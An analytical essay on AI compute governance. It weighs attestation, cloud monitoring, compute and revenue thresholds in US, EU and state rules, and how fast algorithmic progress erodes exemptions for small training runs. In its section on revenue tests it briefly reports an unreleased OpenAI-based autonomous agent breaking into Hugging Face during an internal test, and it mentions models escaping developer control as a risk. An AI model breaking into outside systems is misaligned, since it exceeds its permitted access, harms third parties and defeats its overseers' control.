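An export rule that the US Commerce Department drafted and withdrew in early 2026 would have increased scrutiny with the size of the shipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have qualified for quick approval. Buyers of more would have had to disclose how they used their machines and admit American inspectors. An official told Reuters that the proposal never got beyond an early stage, so it is little evidence of settled policy, but it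 shows that a government can reserve inspection for large installations.

A regulator often needs to know only whether a developer followed a rule, and doesn't need to see the work itself. Attestation lets a computer prove what software it is running. Suppose a training run must stay below 10^26 operations. The regulator and the developer agree on a small program that counts operations, and both can read its code. The chip's manufacturer stores a secret signing key inside the chip when making it, and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the chip's signature.

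When the training run starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software on it, including the counting program. Even a slight change to that software would produce a different fingerprint. The regulator then sends a random number, and the chip signs a message that contains this number, the fingerprint and whether the total is still below the limit. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old answer. The regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. It learns whether the total is below the limit, but not the total itself.

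Confidential computing protects everything else. The processor encrypts data in its memory while it works, so even the machine's owner can't read it. A hospital could train a model on patient records in a rented data centre without the data centre's operator or the regulator seeing them.

A chip can attest only to its own work, so a developer could run an attested job in one building and a secret one in another. Better encryption cannot fix this. To rule it out, a regulator needs to know where the large clusters are and who controls them, so even the most private way of checking the work requires giving up some privacy about the hardware.

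Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its data-centre chips since the H100, and customers use it to protect their data from cloud companies. Its use for satisfying regulators is much less developed. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that providers might be able to offer such proofs after further research. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures, which suggests that none had adopted the technique by 2026.

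Regulation also creates a harder security problem than ordinary business does. A cloud customer can choose a reputable data centre, but a regulator has to check a developer that owns the machines, keeps them in its own building, and may gain a lot from a false answer. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses inexpensive equipment placed between a processor and its memory to extract the secret attestation keys of Intel server chips. Anyone who has such a key can forge the answers. In 2026 attestation could probably support other evidence about a cooperative developer but not replace inspection of a hostile one.

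### Will monitoring spread to small users?

Critics can accept that all these checks start with large users and still fear that they will spread to everyone else. Once providers have built a system to identify customers and classify their jobs, they can easily extend it to more people. Heim and colleagues defend such duties by comparing them with existing ones. Banks look for money laundering, airlines check passengers' names, and cloud companies must detect and report images of child sexual abuse. A critic could use the same examples to argue that private companies have gradually come to monitor their customers for the state.

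*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a dissertation by Kembery (2024), argues that dangerous capabilities may move to small, decentralised systems that rules for large clusters would miss, and that governance should include decentralised compute. It also warns about over-regulation and looks for methods that preserve privacy. But if small systems became dangerous, a government would have a real safety reason to monitor them, and would find it harder to keep promises it made when only large systems seemed dangerous.

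A threshold can come to cover more customers without anyone deciding to extend it. The limit in the November 2026 rule is a fixed processing speed, equal to that of about 750 chips of the H100's generation. With chips four times as fast, a customer would reach it with fewer than 190.

Financial regulators have faced this argument before. In 2020 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US anti-money-laundering agency, proposed identity checks on certain cryptocurrency transfers above $10,000 and record-keeping above $3,000. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026), banks would have had to collect details about people who were not their customers and had only sent or received the money. Another plan from 2020 would have greatly lowered the amount at which firms collect identifying information on transfers into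 or out of the US. FinCEN withdrew the cryptocurrency proposal in October 2026. It withdrew the other in November, according to Keely's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* (2026).

Both sides can cite this episode. FinCEN tried to reach smaller transactions and people further away, as critics would expect, and it did not succeed. But no court or statute stopped it. FinCEN said it dropped the proposals as part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda, and a later administration could propose the same rules again.

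Defenders of monitoring reply that the law can limit which data a regulator collects, how long anyone keeps it and what they may use it for. How well these limits work depends on who can change them. The Bureau of Industry and Security once advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau's November rule on remote access departs from this advice, and that the bureau had earlier supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The rule took effect on publication, before public comment. The bureau was able to abandon advice that businesses had relied on without waiting for Congress to act.

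A statute is harder to get around. The Stored Communications Act was already in force in 2024, so CDT could argue that the department had no right to the data it wanted, which is a stronger position than asking it to show restraint. A law on compute monitoring could likewise forbid the use of monitoring records for tax, immigration or ordinary policing, and set a date for deleting them. Congress could repeal those limits, but it would have to do so in public. Records that nobody collects can't be misused, which favours exempting small users from the checks rather than promising to ignore what the checks find.

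### Who can be left out at little cost

Customers who rent too little computing power for a frontier training run are the clearest case for an exemption. The provider can identify them from billing records, so they do not have to prove anything, and a regulator would lose almost no information about frontier training by exempting them. This group includes nearly all students, university groups and small companies. The main risk is that one developer splits a large job among many small accounts. The developer would need at least 27 accounts to assemble 20,000 chips if each account had no more than 750, and would have to make chips in separate accounts, perhaps with different providers, work together at close to full speed. Providers could look for groups of accounts that share a payer or exchange heavy traffic without questioning other small customers.

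Owners of consumer hardware can be exempt from location checks for a similar reason. So can people who only use a finished model on someone else's servers, because they don't control the chips. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their scheme.

Exemptions by nationality are harder to justify, because they require everyone to prove where they come from, and a domestic developer can cause a catastrophe as easily as a foreign one. They make more sense in export controls, where the purpose is to keep computing power from particular countries, but even there a provider could skip the ownership questions for customers who rent only a few chips. An exemption by purpose, like the one for recommender systems, takes away little privacy when the customer's business is obvious and the amount of computing power is modest, but somebody eventually has to check the claimed purpose of a very large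 cluster.

The largest customers should not be exempt from identifying themselves or reporting how much compute they use. They are few, they can handle the paperwork, and their providers already have most of this information. The case for exempting them from routine inspection of their code and data is much stronger, at least while there is no specific reason to suspect them. This assumes that the dangerous training runs are the large ones. If a run small enough for a small account can produce a dangerous model, billing records will not be enough to detect it.

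## How much computing is too little to regulate?

A rule that exempts small training runs needs a compute threshold, and someone has to determine which runs fall below it. Legislators have mostly set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, far more than a university can afford. Several have added a test of the developer's revenue or spending, so that a small company avoids the heaviest duties even if it trains a large model. In October 2026, a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic started a debate about whether 10^25 still marks the frontier.

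### Estimating the compute in a training run

One way to estimate training compute starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on, each a little shorter than an average English word. To predict one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

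The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Meta reported about 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s for the same model, at roughly 40% utilisation (the share of a chip's top speed achieved in practice). With a top speed of 990 teraFLOP (9.9 × 10^14 operations) per second, that comes to 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The two estimates differ by about 16%, which doesn't matter here because both are well above 10^25 and well below 10^26.

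Now take a university department with 64 H100s, which it runs for 30 days at 40% utilisation. Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds, so the total is

64 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (2.592 × 10^6) ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

A department that ran about 64 chips for a month would use about 150 times less computing than a threshold of 10^25 operations, and 1,500 times less than one of 10^26. Renting the chips would cost about $260,000 at the price of $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues used. By a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, the department could train a model with 23 billion parameters, which is a serious research project. To reach 10^25 operations in the same month, it would need about 9,700 chips.

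The formulas are simple, but people can put the wrong numbers into them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU's threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the threshold. Most leading companies no longer publish their token counts or chip-hours, so outsiders also have to guess these numbers.

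A law must also specify which computing counts. Developers now do a lot of training after the first long run, much of it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. California's law and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 both count this later training. The guidelines also count the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Neither counts the computing users need to run the finished model, although a model often gives better answers when it can compute for longer.

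### Who falls outside each rule

The table shows what keeps a developer or a model outside each rule. Some of these rules place lighter duties on smaller developers, so a developer too small to meet the company-size test may still have some duties.

| Rule | Outside because of compute | Outside because of company size |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | For systemic-risk duties, 10^25 FLOP or less unless the Commission designates the model. For any general-purpose duties, 10^23 or less as a guide | No test |
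| California's SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 or less | For the heaviest duties, revenue of $500 million or less in the previous year |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 or less | The same $500 million line |
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill, July 2026) | 10^26 or less | For the large tier, revenue of $50 million or less, or AI spending below $1 billion, over 36 months. For the very large tier, $5 billion or less, or below $10 billion |
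| AI Kill Switch Act (US House bill, July 2026) | Training compute that costs $100 million or less | Systems that earned their operator less than $500 million in the previous year |
| Anthropic's proposed framework (June 2026) | 10^25 or less | AI revenue of $500 million or less and AI research spending of $1 billion or less |
| Executive Order 14110 (history, revoked January 2025) | 10^26 or less, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | No test |
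| AI Diffusion Rule (history, withdrawn May 2025) | For weights of unpublished models, 10^26 or less. For chip exports, up to about 1,700 H100s a year per recipient | No test |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high training thresholds in US bills to Executive Order 14110, and notes that American legislators often add a test of cost or revenue. The order had a separate reporting threshold for data centres, at a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days to control chip exports worldwide, had an exception for small quantities of up to 1,700 H100s. At 30% utilisation, that many chips would take more than six years to perform 10^26 operations.

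The EU has the lowest threshold for a finished model. The Commission's guidelines say a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The department in the example would cross that threshold if it trained a language model on its 64 chips for 46 days instead of 30. If it then released the model in Europe, its duties would mostly concern documentation and copyright. A model above 10^23 that does only one narrow job, such as playing chess, does not count as general-purpose.

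The state laws have converged. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, explains that Governor Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's. An earlier version of the bill used a different measure, which LawAI, a legal research institute, describes as spending at least $100 million on training. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes the three laws as apparently coordinated and notes that only Illinois requires an independent audit of a laboratory's safety practices. Falling outside a definition therefore matters more in Illinois, because the developer avoids an outside inspection as well as a duty to publish documents.

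People who object to state regulation may still oppose a bill with a high threshold. Utah's HB 286 would have covered developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on those that earned at least $500 million a year, so it posed no danger to start-ups in Utah. The White House nevertheless told the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died in the senate.

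#### Companies that modify someone else's model

Most companies that work with large models did not train them. They download a model or get access to one, then fine-tune it, training it a little further for their own purpose. If the original model was above the compute threshold for regulation, does the company inherit the original developer's duties?

The Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the company's own training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A company that doesn't know the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. A third of Llama 3.1's compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or 190 times what the university's 64 chips can do in a month. Nearly everyone who fine-tunes a large model is therefore exempt, and the few who aren't have resources comparable with the original developer's.

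The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is less clear. It counts both the original training run and any fine-tuning that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this could turn a downloaded model into a new frontier model after an afternoon of fine-tuning. But the bill also defines a frontier developer as one that has "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, which suggests that the term is meant for the original developer. A sentence like the Commission's would settle the question, and start-ups need it most.

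#### Revenue tests and the laboratory that sells nothing

The company-size tests differ in how they combine revenue and spending. To count as large under the FRONTIER Act, a developer and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A laboratory that has raised several billion dollars from investors but doesn't sell anything would fail the revenue test, however powerful its models. Anthropic's framework covers developers that pass either test, so it would cover that laboratory. SB 53 has only a revenue test, so the laboratory would also avoid that law's heaviest duties.

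Having no customers shouldn't be enough to exempt a company, because a model can harm outsiders even if they can't use it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after the disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of covered systems, but it would not have applied to this one because it covers only systems that a company offers to others.

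That bill also measures compute in dollars. At the price and utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assumed, $100 million buys about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. If prices halve, it buys twice as many, so the exemption covers larger training runs without anyone amending the law. A threshold in FLOP stays fixed, so more people can afford to reach it as prices fall. A dollar threshold suits a legislator who mainly wants to spare small companies, but it's a worse choice for one who thinks that a certain amount of training is dangerous, because cheaper chips don't make a given model less dangerous.

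The FRONTIER Act sets a compute threshold in FLOP, alongside thresholds for revenue and spending. An official at the Department of Commerce would review them at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The bill tells the official to include every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, but raising the thresholds can only exclude developers. If a new training method made models trained with 10^25 operations as dangerous as today's largest, the department would need Congress to extend the law to them.

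### A filter or a measure of risk?

The best defence of compute thresholds gives them a limited role. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute should be a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and that the results of that closer look should determine what the developer has to do. They don't think a FLOP count alone should determine which safety measures a model needs.

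Supporters of compute thresholds think compute is a good basis for deciding which models to regulate because, on average, models trained with more of it can do more. A developer can also calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Compute is easy to measure and fairly hard to fake without losing performance, and a high threshold exempts small developers from the paperwork.

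Some false alarms are acceptable in a filter. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer pays only for a notification and some tests. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is the serious error, because the model won't be examined further. Heim and Koessler recognise this weakness and would combine compute with other measures for later decisions.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, thinks this weakness makes thresholds unworkable in their present form. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Better data, further training after the main run, access to tools and more computation when the model is used can all improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training compute. Policymakers who set a threshold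 of 10^26 are therefore claiming to know what models trained with that much compute will be able to do, and she thinks nobody has a good record of predicting this.

One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which far smaller models such as Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. Falcon is about 22 times as large as Llama 3 8B but took only about five times as much compute to train, because Meta trained the smaller model on over four times as much text (roughly 15 trillion tokens against 3.5 trillion). Still, a law with a compute threshold between the two would have regulated the worse model and exempted the better one.

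Hooker's evidence is strongest against using compute to rank models that are fairly close in scale. It is less relevant to models a thousand times apart, and training on the university's 64 chips would use less than a thousandth of 10^26 operations. Her criticism also applies more to specialised models than to general ones. Executive Order 14110 had a lower threshold for biological models, but the state laws and the FRONTIER Act do not. Their definitions cover only models "trained on a broad data set" or designed for general use, so a narrow biological model would be exempt at any size.

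If governments do use thresholds, Hooker would have them move as the field advances, for instance by covering only the top few percent of models, and would combine them with other indicators in a risk index. With a moving threshold, older models would drop out of the regulated group instead of accumulating in it. But developers could no longer tell in advance whether their next model will be covered, because that would depend on what their competitors train in the meantime. That loses the predictability that Heim and Koessler consider one of the main advantages of using compute.

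California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also starts at 10^26. But the two bills ask for very different things, and a crude threshold is easier to accept when, as in SB 53, the duty attached to it is to publish a safety plan. CSIS notes that SB 1047 would have placed obligations on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, whereas Brookings describes SB 53 as choosing transparency and disclosure over restrictions on what models can do.

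### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose applying frontier rules to companies rather than individual models. The test would be something like a company's total annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an illustrative threshold. The duties would cover a company's whole operation, and companies below the threshold would have none of them, whatever they trained.

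Their main reason is that many of the risks come from what a company does, and a rule about a particular model can miss them. Poor security may let thieves copy the weights. Staff may give an unfinished model too much access to internal systems, or use one model to design the next. A company may also combine several models that each fall below a threshold into one product. The Hugging Face breach, a year after they wrote, for example, arose from a company's own testing.

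This approach also helps newcomers. A start-up can check its spending in its accounts and doesn't have to work out whether a particular fine-tuned model counts. As training gets cheaper, a small company can train what used to be a frontier model without becoming regulated. Banks and insurers already work under similar rules, with supervisors examining how the whole institution manages risk.

But spending is also an imperfect proxy. A carmaker or an advertising company could spend $1 billion a year on AI without ever building a general-purpose model, and would then face rules about risks it doesn't create. A small team that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model would not be covered. Neither would a company that moved spending into a subsidiary, unless the law counted related companies' spending together, as the FRONTIER Act does with "affiliates". Foreign developers' accounts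 may be hard to check. Inspectors also can't see a research budget the way they can see a data centre, which is one of the arguments for using compute instead.

Legislators have mostly combined the two, using compute to decide which companies are frontier developers and revenue or spending to decide how much each must do. Under the FRONTIER Act, each higher tier carries every lower tier's duties, according to a summary from the office of one of its sponsors (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A large developer must publish its framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year. A very large one must also submit to an assessment by a government-licensed organisation.

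The order of the tests matters because a developer with no model above 10^26 operations is exempt from every duty, whatever its size. This exempts the carmaker, but also the small team with a dangerous model that took little compute to train. The start-up with one very large model has only the lightest duties. A combined test protects more people from unnecessary regulation than a single test does, but it also misses the risks that either would miss alone.

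There is less agreement about whether a company-size test should exempt a developer from every duty. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act added a revenue requirement to the basic definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, dropped the requirement a month later. As introduced, it gives some duties to any developer with a model above 10^26, even one without revenue.

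### Anthropic's draft and the line at 10^25

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework that called for mandatory independent safety testing and for government power to block dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reports that it would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations whose developers earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* gives the same thresholds.

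On 16 October Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill, which became known as the AEGIS Act, based on the framework. The next day David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked the bill's compute threshold, asking whether 10^25 was still the frontier. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the draft's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

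A training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations no longer marks the frontier. GPT-4 was the first model to pass it, in 2023. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models, with about two announced each month during 2024. The largest training runs have since passed 10^26, and a threshold there would also stop marking the frontier within a few years. Epoch projected in 2025 that about ten notable models would exceed 10^26 by 2026, and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26.

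At the rental price that Sastry and colleagues used, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $50 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. If compute became ten times cheaper, the same run would cost $5 million, and a threshold based on compute alone would then cover many young companies.

Anthropic's framework uses size tests as well as a compute threshold. A start-up that spends $5 million on a training run is far below $1 billion in research spending or $500 million in AI revenue. Sacks's charge therefore depends on whether the bill keeps those tests and which duties they limit. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the tests to the framework and says only that the bill "materializes" its ideas. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that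 the bill represented the framework's proposals. If the tests apply to every duty, Sacks is wrong about start-ups. If they apply to only some duties, or if the drafters left them out, he has found a serious fault, which the drafters could fix by adding one sentence.

A stronger version of his objection applies even with the tests in place. The dollar thresholds are fixed, while AI revenue is growing across the software industry. A company that sells accounting software could pass $500 million in AI revenue and train a model above 10^25 FLOP for its own customers while still being far from the frontier. "Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration, and the companies at risk of being regulated would be medium-sized and large ones, which can better afford compliance than the start-ups he mentioned.

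Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of official approval. Liability applies after harm occurs, however much compute a developer uses. The EU's new strict liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026, can make a producer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. A two-person company with a small model can be sued under a law like that, and one successful claim could put it out of business. Sacks's approach would let more people start without asking for approval, but small companies would still have to pay for harm their products cause.

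#### The objection from the other side

People who want stronger regulation attacked the same draft for being too weak. Their complaints mostly concerned the bill's effects on the companies it covered, but its treatment of state law also matters for exemptions.

The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators would review each developer and tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to CNA, the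 draft also explicitly bars any other federal agency from suspending a model.

thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, collected the reactions. Ramakrishnan, the co-author of the proposal to regulate companies, called the bill "astonishingly bad". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. He thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. Charlie Bullock of LawAI was milder. He found it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave regulators almost no power to write detailed rules and less power to shut down a model in an emergency. He also pointed out a respectable reason for limiting both powers, which is that a president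 could abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had some experience of this danger, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. In a later comment Bullock criticised the draft for not requiring auditors to have a government licence, because unlicensed auditors would compete to offer laboratories the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

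Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft was a translation of the framework, meant for discussion, and did not include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes him promising to clarify that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Stanciuc (2026) reported the planned revision on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The changes Cimino described concern state law and the power to block models, so they would not address Sacks's complaint about the compute threshold.

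A developer below the federal threshold may still have duties under California or New York law, unless a federal law preempts, or overrides, those state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If a court also applied that bar to developers below the threshold of 10^26 operations, they would be exempt from the federal duties and from any new state duties of those kinds, even for a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

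In November 2026 Trahan proposed to change this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her outline of 19 November would leave more protective state laws in force, and that she had not released the full text ten days later. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Under her version a state could set its own threshold below 10^26, so a developer that stayed just under the federal threshold would have to check the law in every state where it does business.

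## Does an exemption for small-scale computing stay safe as AI gets cheaper?

An exemption for small training runs is safe only while small runs can't produce dangerous models. Better training methods keep lowering the amount of compute needed for a given ability, so a threshold that works this year may be too high in three years. Nobody knows how fast this happens, and published estimates of the yearly improvement range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Developers can also give a small model abilities that can't be inferred from its training compute. The main counterargument is that the largest developers usually reach new abilities first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare.

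### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers call the improvement in methods algorithmic progress. Suppose it divides the compute needed for some ability by a factor g each year. If the ability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

The requirement has fallen to a tenth when g^t = 10, which gives

t = ln 10 / ln g

At g = 3, a tenfold drop in the required compute takes 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. A developer could then reach an ability that takes 10^26 operations today with only 10^25, far below the American thresholds.

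The most widely used value of g, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). This estimate covers only pre-training, the first long training run, for language models from 2012 to 2023.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that a year of better methods raises capability as much as a roughly sixfold increase in compute. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale of capability. Within three generations of Meta's Llama models, compute alone raised capability by 0.168 units each time it grew by a factor of e, about 2.7. Among the most capable models, better methods added 0.297 units a year, equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of Llama generation. Llama 2 alone gives 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range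 runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. For each level of capability, the post fits a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The median line shows that compute falling by a factor of 16 a year, while an average weighted by the author's own judgement gives a factor of 60. The post's forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with a range from 2 to 200.

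Trend lines fitted to so few models can give absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace held for a year, the improvement would be a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. The article's best guess for g, the yearly improvement factor, is 10, with a range from 2 to 50.

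The table applies each rate to a tenfold fall, from 10^26 to 10^25, and to a fall from 10^26 to 6.6 × 10^22, the amount a university department's 64 chips can do in a month.

| Yearly improvement (g) | Source | Time to fall tenfold | Time to reach 64 chips for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 years | 6.7 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 4.1 years |
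| 10 | Epoch AI | 1 year | 3.2 years |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 10 months | 2.6 years |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 1.8 years |

These rates measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied models that advanced the frontier and excluded those that had learned from a larger model. MIRI measured catch-up, the least compute needed to repeat what another developer has already done. Catch-up is closer to what matters for an exemption, because the worry is that a small developer will repeat a large one's dangerous result, but it also has the weakest data.

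Falling prices are a poor substitute for any of these estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites evidence that the price of using a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. On one test of graduate-level science, better algorithms accounted for a factor of only about 3.2 a year. The rest came from cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and other factors.

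### Does the same rate hold for small models?

The formula assumes that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that it doesn't. An earlier estimate had attributed a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Together, these improvements accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold. Other improvements, which they took from the literature, contributed a further factor of less than 10, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained at small scale.

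Gundlach and colleagues traced much of the missing gain to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the design it replaced grows with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer needed about a sixth of the older design's compute at 10^15 operations and a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is like this, large developers benefit most from it, and dangerous abilities will take longer to reach small machines than the table suggests. But the experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 10^23. They also did not test the effect of better training data.

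In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found much faster progress among small models. At the frontier, greater compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score on a broad knowledge test fell 50-fold over that period, from about 10^23.1 operations to 10^21.4. On the university's 64 chips, that is a fall from almost two months to little more than a day. Across all developers, including small ones, the fall in compute was close to 8,000-fold.

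Both results can be right, because Gundlach and colleagues tested mainly the design of the model, while Mertens and colleagues measured everything developers did, including choosing better data and learning from larger models. But the score in question was 15%, after an adjustment for guessing, and a model at that level is not dangerous. The safety of the exemption depends on whether the compute needed for the most advanced abilities falls as quickly as it did for elementary ones, which is still unknown.

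The rate also seems to vary by skill. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) estimates the score a developer could expect from a given pre-training budget and tests whether that estimate holds as the field advances. On four of six tests, a relationship fitted to older models still predicted the achievable scores of newer ones well, but in mathematics the achievable score kept rising. A regulator who tracked only an average of many tests could therefore miss rapid improvement in a skill that matters, such as finding flaws in software.

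Strict limits on compute could speed up progress at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that recent methods may favour large runs because developers had more and more compute and looked for methods that would use it. If a cap limited those developers to small runs, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well at that scale.

### Small biological models

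Some dangerous abilities may never have needed a large training run. Biological models learn from protein or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations or design new proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the same abilities could help someone change a pathogen's traits or how it interacts with the immune system.

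*Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the research organisation GovAI, contrasts the more familiar worry that chatbots might help a novice do what experts can already do with the danger that biological tools might help an expert do something new and make a more deadly attack possible. GovAI points out that reporting rules for models with very large training compute may do little about biological tools. Sastry and colleagues likewise list narrow low-compute models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of compute governance.

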